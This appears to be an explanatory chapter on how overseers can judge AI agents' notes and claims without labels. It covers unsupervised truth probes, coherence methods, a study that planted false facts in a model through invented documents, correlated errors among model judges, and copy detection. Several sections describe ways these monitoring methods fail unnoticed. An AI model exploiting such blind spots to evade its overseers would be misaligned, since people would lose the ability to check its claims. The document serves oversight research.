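*ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) compares how accurately models judge claims from their own knowledge and with a thorough web search, using 500 claims from AVeriTeC. Each claim has one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. Without evidence, GPT-4o gave the right verdict for 53.2% of claims, the best result of three models, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B did so for 52.0%. The ClaimCheck system, built on Qwen3-4B, reached 76.4%. It plans web searches, summarises the useful pages, decides whether it needs more, and then gives a verdict. The search excluded pages published after each claim so that the system couldn't find the fact-checkers' answer.

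The models did worse without evidence than the 53.2% figure suggests. A checker that always answered "refuted" would have beaten all three, since 61.0% of the claims were refuted.

Part of the improvement came from the model's reasoning rather than from searching. On a sample of 100 claims, ClaimCheck scored 75% when the model reasoned at length at every stage and 54% when it didn't reason at any stage. Replacing the model with one eight times larger made no clear difference. Search evidence therefore seems to help only if the model reasons through it carefully.

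### Finding truth without labels

INTRA and SAPLMA need labelled claims for training, which are hard to get when nobody knows the answers. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels. It turns each question into two statements, such as "Is the head office in Rotterdam? Yes" and "Is the head office in Rotterdam? No", and records the model's activations for both. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from those of each "Yes" statement, and does the same for the "No" statements. Otherwise, the main difference between the two sets of activations would come from the final word.

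The probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training makes the following loss as small as possible over all the pairs:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the negation test from forecasting, and the other penalises the probe for avoiding a decision.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
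| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers, so someone has to use outside information to determine which end of the method's scale means "true". A more serious problem is that the two statements differ in other properties besides truth. If the prompt mentions that a character called Alice thinks the office is in Rotterdam, "Yes" agrees with Alice and "No" disagrees. A probe for agreement with Alice would have just as small a loss as a probe for truth. Sebastian Farquhar and others showed in 2023 that contrast-consistent search sometimes learns features of this kind.

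### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a stronger method, internal coherence maximization. It looks for a set of labels that seem to the model to belong together. For claims xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the score of a whole set is

score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

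The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. Contradictions are counted with simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be right. The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, sets the balance between the sum and the number of contradictions.

There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the method builds one up gradually:

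1. Give eight randomly chosen claims random labels.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of all the others.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two claims involved and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls by an amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually shrinks, so that the search rarely accepts bad changes later on.
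5. Repeat from step 2.

The search can correct its random starting labels because it can return to earlier claims. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

They then trained Llama models on the labels the search produced and tested them on new examples. The table compares their accuracy with that of the same models trained on other labels, and with that of contrast-consistent search.

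| Task | Its own labels | Correct labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
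| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not reported |

On three of the tasks, the method came within about a point of training on correct labels, but some of the test material may have been in the models' training data, which Wen and colleagues could not inspect.

The method can only draw out what the model has already learned. To demonstrate this, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun and used the method to label the better poem in each pair. It did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems would favor ones that mention the sun.

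The errors in the labels also seem to follow the model's views. When Wen and colleagues replaced the labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the models did clearly worse. The researchers suggest that the method's labels fit the model's understanding of the task more closely. If so, the method's labels are unlikely to correct a misunderstanding the model already has.

### Three conditions under which these methods fail

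Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that the usual tests are too easy because truth tends to be the most prominent feature of the data, about half the claims are true, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested contrast-consistent search, a few other probes, and a method similar to internal coherence maximization that uses less compute and repeatedly labels examples by prompting the model with its own earlier labels. They also tested easy-to-hard probes, which learn from labelled statements that one number is larger than another and then judge harder claims.

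To make another feature more prominent than truth, they took pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added that a professor agreed with a randomly chosen one. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one of the solutions mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense mostly lowered it by less than 2. The effect was stronger on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, most methods still sorted the statements by political leaning.

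To test the probes on unbalanced data, the researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malicious software. Nearly all commands in real logs are safe, so they trained the probes on data that was 99% or 100% safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use this data, had an AUROC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but 0.67 with the 8B version. Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. On maths solutions, contrast-consistent search did at least as well when all the training examples were wrong as when half were, but significantly worse when all were right. Canavan and colleagues were surprised that it did well with only wrong examples.

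To test the methods on questions with no answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and leave the opinions in the middle. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths. The share would be nearly all for an ideal method and half for one that was equally decisive about both. Every method without full supervision stayed below 60%, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

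Combining methods sometimes helped. The researchers trained a probe using contrast-consistent search and easy labelled statements together. They also pooled up to 256 probes, weighting them by their agreement with each other or their accuracy on the easy statements. On the PolitiFact data, some of these pools were the only methods that tracked factual correctness more than politics. But no combination worked reliably on all the datasets, and the easy statements still need labels, though these take little effort to produce.

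These conditions are likely to occur together in an agent's memory. Most notes may be true, some concern private matters that the model has no information about, and an official tone could be easier for a probe to detect than truth. Canavan and colleagues add that nobody may notice when a method fails, because overseers use these methods when they have no answers to check the results against.

### Coherence as a regularizer

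It may seem odd that a model can become more accurate without receiving any new information. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain it by treating coherence as a regularizer, a penalty that stops a learner from adopting an arbitrary rule just because it fits a few known answers. They define the coherence of a complete set of answers as

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

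This is the log probability the model gives to all the answers together. Internal coherence maximization uses a close variant in which each label depends on all the others instead of only the earlier ones.

The most coherent set of answers can differ from the best separate answers. In an example from the paper, someone has to say which sauce they use on burgers and on fries. A model gives mayonnaise on both a probability of 0.30, and it gives 0.175 to each of four combinations without mayonnaise, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Taken separately, mayonnaise has a probability of 0.30 on either food, lower than the 0.35 for mustard on burgers or ketchup on fries. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, so it is the most coherent.

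With its sign reversed, coherence is the number of bits needed to write the answers down using a code based on the model's probabilities. This connects it with a standard result in learning theory. Suppose we know the right answers to N randomly chosen questions, and find what share of them a set of answers gets right. With probability 1 − δ, this share differs from the set's accuracy on all the questions by at most

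√((−2 × coherence + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the limit is 23 percentage points for a set that takes 50 bits to describe and 71 points for one that takes 500 bits. A coherent set that fits the known answers is therefore less likely to do so by luck.

The limit depends on which probabilities define coherence. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when these probabilities are closest to the distribution that produced the right answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that distribution, because it has learned from the largest sample. On this account, the pretraining data already contains the missing supervision, and making the answers coherent applies it consistently.

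Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns a lower bound for unusually bad outcomes, so another regularizer might do better in typical cases. They ran no comparison. The theorem also assumes some known answers, whereas internal coherence maximization uses none. They conjecture, on heuristic grounds, that optimising coherence alone has the same effect under certain conditions, because the pretrained model has already learned from labelled material.

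In one of their experiments, a small Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 maths problems, using its other answers as examples. Its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Picking the best round of each run would have given an average of 45.9%, though some of that gain would be due to chance. They warn that a model can push coherence too far. They suggest stopping when accuracy begins to decline, but an overseer without an answer key would not see the decline.

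### Falsehoods that are common in the training data

Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that their method might settle on a coherent falsehood, such as a conspiracy theory. This is a version of the isolation objection to coherentism. They answer that most such falsehoods contradict the pretraining data, so the model assigns them a low probability from the start. This is reasonable for eccentric theories, but a falsehood that is common in the training data does not contradict it. The theorem measures accuracy by agreement with the distribution that produced the right answers, while a pretrained model approximates the distribution of what people wrote. The two distributions differ wherever people often wrote something false.

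Suppose the supplier is in Antwerp, but 70% of the texts that mention it give a Rotterdam address copied from an old directory, with a matching Dutch telephone number and postcode. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the Rotterdam answers a coherence of −0.51 bits and the Antwerp answers −1.74 bits. Choosing the most coherent set of answers would therefore give the wrong city every time, instead of 70% of the time.

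Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth by training models from scratch on maths texts in which each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. When all the errors followed one false rule, it gave 48.8%, and models with up to 3 billion parameters gave between 49% and 51%. The models therefore modestly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent rule.

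When most of the solutions followed the false rule, the model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. However, for one false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, the model preferred the correct solution, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why. He makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and learn from much more varied text.

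Results on TruthfulQA are more encouraging. Its questions are about common misconceptions, yet internal coherence maximization reached 90.9% accuracy. This may be because a famous misconception also attracts published corrections, so a model can learn both the false belief and the fact that it is false. A mistake copied from an old directory may have no published correction, so the TruthfulQA results provide little evidence about such cases.

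Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, came closer to the case of an uncorrected mistake by planting falsehoods themselves. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents about a false fact, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The documents built a coherent story around the falsehood, with supporting details and consequences. The models generally used the false fact in related tasks and defended it in arguments. Telling a model that its training had included something false only slightly reduced its belief in most of the planted facts.

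Standard truth probes mostly classified the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The exceptions were the most blatant falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model, using a mixture of planted falsehoods, planted truths and ordinary facts, all with correct labels. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but they missed every invented event dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. One invented event was the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. The probes may also have detected something other than falsehood, since the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

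A wrong contract date, unlike a wrong law of gravity, would not conflict with anything else the model knows. If a developer trained a model on an agent's notes that gave the date as 30 June, a probe might well classify that date as true whatever the contract said. Consulting a second model would not necessarily help. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) reports that truth probes can transfer from one model to another, which leaves open whether the two models would make the same mistakes.

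## Several sources and the errors they share

If one model may have learned a falsehood from its training data, an overseer can ask others. Suppose three models from different companies all give Rotterdam as a supplier's head office. Their agreement is strong evidence if their mistakes are unrelated. But if all three learned from web pages that copied the same old directory, they would agree on Rotterdam even if the supplier had moved to Antwerp. One recent invoice showing the supplier's address could then be better evidence than answers from ten more models, because the supplier's billing system didn't get the address from the directory.

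Triangulation means comparing sources that could go wrong in different ways, so its value depends on how the sources fail rather than on how many there are.

### Counting effective votes

A formula from the statistics of surveys, which Leslie Kish set out in 1965, gives a rough measure of how much independent information a group of sources provides. Give each source a score of 1 for every question it gets wrong and 0 for every question it gets right. The correlation ρ between two sources' scores is 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions, and 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. If N sources have the same variance σ² and every pair has the correlation ρ, the variance of their average score is

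(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Independent sources would have a variance of σ² / N. The correlated group therefore varies as much as a smaller group of independent sources, whose size is

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For nine judges with a correlation of 0.4, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.4), or about 2.1.

| Number of sources | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
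| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The number of effective votes can't exceed 1/ρ, however many sources an overseer adds. The formula describes how much averaging reduces variation, so it is only a guide to how accurate a majority vote will be.

Repeated answers from a single model are an extreme case of sources sharing errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30 copies. As a team grows, its most common answer settles on whatever the model says most often, whether right or wrong. On school maths problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time. At least one of 30 copies was right 54.4% of the time, but voting did little better than a single copy. On questions requiring rough numerical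 estimates, about 87% of the squared error came from biases common to all of a model's answers to a question, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%. Mixing different models improved the estimates, but on questions with a definite answer, mixed teams did not beat their strongest member.

### Nine judges with two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which gives the panel 2.18 effective votes. Adding more models like these could raise that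 to at most about 2.6.

| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel's vote | Accuracy of the best single judge | Accuracy if the judges were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

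The last column comes from simulations in which each judge keeps its own pattern of mistakes but votes independently. For the sentence pairs and explanations, the simulations also account for differences in question difficulty. Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in the main test, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the questions more finely by difficulty.

All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions in the main test, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous answers. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel's vote was right 90.9% of the time when the judges were unanimous and 63.1% of the time when they were not. The likelihood ratio of unanimity in favour of the answer being right was therefore about 3.9, less than the 4.75 for a single report from the careful clerk who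 read the contract.

Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the task.

Changing the prompt didn't help. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy in the main test only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Choosing judges from different companies didn't guarantee independence either, since the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies.

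### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kohli tested only a few judges, which are now dated, but larger studies have found similar results. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. They counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so shared right answers couldn't inflate the result. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

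Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but when two of them are both wrong, they are more likely to be wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues found that shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake.

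In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't show which one.

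The comparison with the best model slightly understates how useful voting is, because some of the 15 models were right less than 60% of the time and nobody could have identified the best one without the answer key. The vote did better than 11 of the 15 models and about ten points better than their average, so an overseer who didn't know which model to trust would have gained by using the vote. Shared errors still made the vote much less accurate than it could have been. If the errors had been independent, a vote among models this accurate would have been right about 98% of the time.

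Several of the hardest questions depended on a document that the prompt left out or a court ruling too recent for the training data. The models failed together because they all lacked the same information. Fifteen models asked about the supplier's private contract would be in the same position, and if most of them guessed the last day of a month, their agreement would not be evidence of the contract's terms.

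Two models can even be close to duplicates. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked several models to find the first mistake in records of a coding agent's work. Two of OpenAI's GPT-6 models picked the same step in 52 of 57 records, while no two of the other main judges agreed on more than 21. The researchers then restarted the agent many times from just before and just after the steps the judges had picked in failed runs. For each GPT-6 model, 30 of the 46 steps it picked had not reduced the agent's chance of success. Their agreement was therefore not evidence that they had found where things went wrong, and counting them as two votes in a consensus would be misleading.

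### Choosing models that differ

An overseer may be able to find models that fail differently without an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure how differently two models write by using file compression. If C(x) is the size of a response x after compression, and xy is two responses joined together, the distance between them is

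(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

Responses with similar wording and structure compress well together, so the distance between them is small. The researchers then scramble the characters in each response and measure the distance again to find how much of it comes only from the responses' length and the characters they use, and they remove that part.

Researchers used the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts to select the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible teams of five. They then tested these teams on ten unrelated sets of questions. With majority voting, the diverse teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other teams with equally capable members. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 against 71.6.

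About one wrong answer in ten disappeared, a modest but useful gain for a method that needs only the models' ordinary output, but most of the wrong majorities remained. When the researchers required four of the five models to agree, the diverse teams answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they answered. Differences in what the responses meant did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers had accounted for differences in how the models wrote.

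### False agreement between two models

An overseer who consults a second model is in most danger when both models accept the same false claim, because nothing then prompts a closer look. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. Suppose the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between these errors. Then

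false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The table gives the share of false claims that both models accept. If the models' errors were independent, this share would be p₁p₂, and the excess comes from correlation.

| Each model wrongly accepts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.26 | Correlation 0.36 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of false claims | 4.0% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 20% |
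| 10% of false claims | 1.0% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 10% |

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, halving both error rates helps about as much as removing the correlation.

Suppose each model accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and an overseer starts with a probability of 0.70 that the head office is in Rotterdam. If one model accepts the claim, the likelihood ratio is 4.5 and the probability rises to 0.91. If a second model also accepts it and their errors are independent, the combined ratio is about 20 and the probability is 0.98. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.36, both models accept 9.8% of false claims. If they both accept 85% of true ones, the ratio is 8.7 and the probability is 0.95. The second model still helps, but much less than an overseer who assumed independent errors would expect.

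Gorbett and colleagues used five datasets to measure false agreement between 15 open models, which ranged from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with truth probes trained on the same models' activations, and set the threshold for the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of claims.

| What the overseer reads | Overlap from error rates alone | Added by correlation | False agreement |
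|---|---|---|---|
| The models' answers | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Truth probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

The probes shared fewer errors because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent. The comparison also favours the probes because they were trained on labelled claims and the models were not.

Combining models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, made their errors less correlated but did little to reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer who can label some claims would do better to measure it for particular pairs than to choose them by family.

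### Certifying some shared errors without labels

False agreement is hard to measure without an answer key, but contradictions reveal part of it. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its complement, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two must be true. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both, an overseer can be certain that they have both accepted the false statement without knowing which one it is.

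The share of pairs in which both models accept both statements is a lower limit on false agreement. The researchers call this limit the consistency floor. In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them, so false agreement is 10%. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both models also accept the true statement, so the floor is 6% and the other 4 shared errors go undetected.

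| First model accepts | Second model accepts | What an overseer can tell without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both statements | Both statements | They share an error |
| Both statements | Only the false one | The first model is wrong somewhere, but the second may be right |
| Only the false one | Only the false one | Nothing, because two models that were both right would look the same |

The bottom row is a shared flip, in which both models reject the truth and accept its opposite. No contradiction check can detect this, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" leaves every answer unchanged. Contrast-consistent search can't determine which end of its scale means "true" for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the floor is the highest lower limit calculable from the answers without further assumptions. The only upper limit is the rate at which both models accept the same statement,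 which is usually far too high to be useful.

How much false agreement the floor catches depends on why the models make mistakes. With the models' ordinary answers, it caught between 71% and 98%, depending on the dataset, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything and so often contradicted themselves. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, the floor caught 30–78%. For the probes it caught 5–77%, because they were trained on both statements in each pair and often labelled the true one false and the false one true. Training a model to be consistent will therefore make this check less useful, even if the model shares as many errors as before.

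The hidden part can be large. On three of the datasets, a typical pair of models jointly accepted some statement in many of the complement pairs. Between 8% and 37% of these jointly accepted statements were false, but the floor could certify only 2–11%. For simple factual statements, such as comparisons of numbers, fewer than 3% of the jointly accepted statements were false.

An overseer could use the test for public facts about the supplier, but the statements in each pair must contradict each other, as "The supplier has an office in Rotterdam" and "The supplier has no office in Rotterdam" do. Accepting both "The supplier has an office in Rotterdam" and "The supplier has an office in Antwerp" proves nothing, because the supplier could have offices in both cities.

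The floor measures how many errors two models share but doesn't show which of their other agreements are wrong. A classifier trained to find these wrong agreements had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new kinds. Ranking the agreed claims by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores needed no further labels and had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.77. An overseer with time to review only some of the agreements could start with the least confident.

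### How shared mistakes reveal copying

The correlations above came from tests with an answer key. Without one, an overseer can still look for signs that sources depend on each other, using a method from editors of old manuscripts. Suppose two medieval copies of a book leave out the same line. Two scribes working from separate, complete copies would be unlikely to skip the same line, so the editor infers that both manuscripts descend from one that had already lost it. Shared correct passages are much weaker evidence of common descent, since any careful copy would contain them. But scribes sometimes combined readings from more than one manuscript. The philologist Paul Maas warned that there was no remedy for this, because the mixing hides the line of descent.

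*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) applies the same idea to websites and compares it to the way teachers catch pupils copying in a multiple-choice quiz. Two good pupils will share many right answers, but they are unlikely to share many wrong ones. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a statistical method for combining sources that may have copied from each other. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes it as the first Bayesian method that allows for copying when finding the truth among conflicting sources.

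The method compares how probable the sources' answers are with and without copying. Let A₁ and A₂ be the accuracies of two sources, n the number of possible false values for a fact, and c the probability that a copier copies any given value. If the sources are independent, they give the same false value with probability

(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

If the second source copies from the first, the probability is

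(1 − A₁)c + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂) / n

The table uses this formula and the matching ones for other outcomes. It assumes that both sources are right 90% of the time, each fact has ten possible false values, and a copier copies 80% of its values.

| What the two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.810 | 0.882 | 1.09 |
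| The same false value | 0.001 | 0.080 | 80 |
| Different values | 0.189 | 0.038 | 0.2 |

One shared mistake is far stronger evidence of copying than many shared correct answers. In an example about US state capitals from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources give the same wrong capital, which is about 49 times as likely if one copied from the other.

In practice, nobody has told the checker which values are false. In *Data Fusion* (2015), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava describe how to estimate this and the copying together:

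1. Start by assuming that all sources are equally accurate.
2. Estimate the probability of copying between each pair of sources from the values they share.
3. Choose the most probable value for each fact, giving less weight to votes that are probably copies.
4. Use the chosen values to estimate each source's accuracy, and return to step 2 until the results settle.

The method has to account for copying, starting with the first vote. Otherwise, a mistake that many sources have copied can win that vote, and those sources will then look like independent ones that agree on the truth.

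The researchers illustrate the problem with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. One source is right about all five people, but two others copy from a source that is wrong about three of them. A simple majority vote therefore gets those three wrong. The three related sources share several false values, which reveals the copying, while the two most accurate sources share only true ones.

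They also tried the method on real lists of authors from 877 online bookshops, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote was right for 71% of the books. Allowing for each shop's accuracy alone raised this to 79%, allowing for copying alone raised it to 83%, and allowing for both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for 58%, so being widely copied was no sign of accuracy.

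The method can still fail if every source repeats the same mistake, because there is then no disagreement to suggest that the value is false. Its basic version also assumes that independent sources spread their mistakes evenly over the false values. Language models don't do this, since Kim's pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Using that figure in the calculation above lowers the likelihood ratio for copying, given a shared false value, from 80 to about 14. A few shared errors between models may therefore come from a tempting wrong answer rather than from copying.

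Some overlaps are too large for that explanation. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both got the same 22% or so of more than 14,000 questions wrong, and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. The overlap doesn't show how the models came to be so similar, but an overseer should not count them as two sources.

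### Two notes from one remark

The same reasoning applies to notes in an agent's memory. Suppose the supplier file contains "Contract ends 30 June, monthly fee €4,200", and the budget file contains "Stop paying the supplier €4,200 a month after 30 June". The notes agree, but both could come from the same remark by a colleague in a meeting. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) calls this co-copying, where several sources copy from one. If the agent instead based the supplier note on the remark and the budget note on the supplier note, the survey would call it transitive copying. In both cases, comparing the notes could reveal that the agent had copied the date wrongly, but not that the colleague was mistaken.

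The overseer can't check the date but may be able to check the fee. Suppose the company's bank statements show that it has always paid €4,500. Both notes then contain the same wrong fee. Notes drawn from two separate documents would be unlikely to share that error, which suggests a common origin, so the overseer should treat the date as coming from one source. If both notes had given the correct fee, the match would have shown very little about their origin.

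Suppose the overseer is 90% sure, because of the wrong fee, that both notes repeat the same remark. Taken alone, each note would give "30 June" 95% of the time if that date is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. The first note raises the probability that the date is right from 0.70 to 0.917. Given the first note, the second will also give "30 June" 99.5% of the time if the date is right and 92% of the time if it is wrong, so its likelihood ratio is only 1.08. It raises the probability to 0.923, whereas an independent note would have raised it to 0.98.

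A shared mistake doesn't prove that two notes came from the same remark. If one model wrote both, it might have misread two separate documents in the same way, for instance by leaving tax out of both fees. Consolidation can also remove odd wording and small slips that would have revealed a common origin. The message history is a better guide where it survives, since it can show what the agent had read before it wrote each note. Without that history, an overseer who has no mistakes to check can't tell from the notes' agreement on 30 June whether they came from two documents or one remark.

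## Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dong and colleagues combined author lists from online bookshops and estimated each shop's accuracy without an answer key. This is possible because accurate sources tend to agree with each other. An overseer could use the same idea to decide how far to trust several AI models that check an agent's notes. Suppose models A, B and C each mark 1,000 notes about suppliers as true or false, and nobody has the right answers.

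### Accuracy from agreement rates

Let a be the probability that model A marks a note correctly, and let b and c be the same for models B and C. The simplest version of the method assumes that each model is equally accurate on true notes and false ones, and that the models' mistakes are conditionally independent. With only two possible answers, A and B agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

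agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2 × agreement − 1 = 4ab − 2a − 2b + 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The quantity 2a − 1 is A's edge over guessing. It is 0 for a model that is right half the time and 1 for a model that is always right. If the three accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 | Product of the edges |
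|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.8 × 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.4 |

The overseer can observe the agreement rates but not the edges. To find A's edge, the overseer multiplies the two results that involve A and divides by the one that doesn't. The edges of B and C cancel out:

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

This gives 2a − 1 = 0.8, so a = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. Two models would not be enough, because an agreement rate of 0.74 could also come from two models that are each right about 85% of the time.

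The method needs a fairly large sample. With 100 notes, an agreement rate typically misses its long-run value by about 5 percentage points. If B and C happened to agree on 57 notes instead of 62, the formula would give A an impossible accuracy of 102%. With 1,000 notes, the typical error falls to about 1.5 points.

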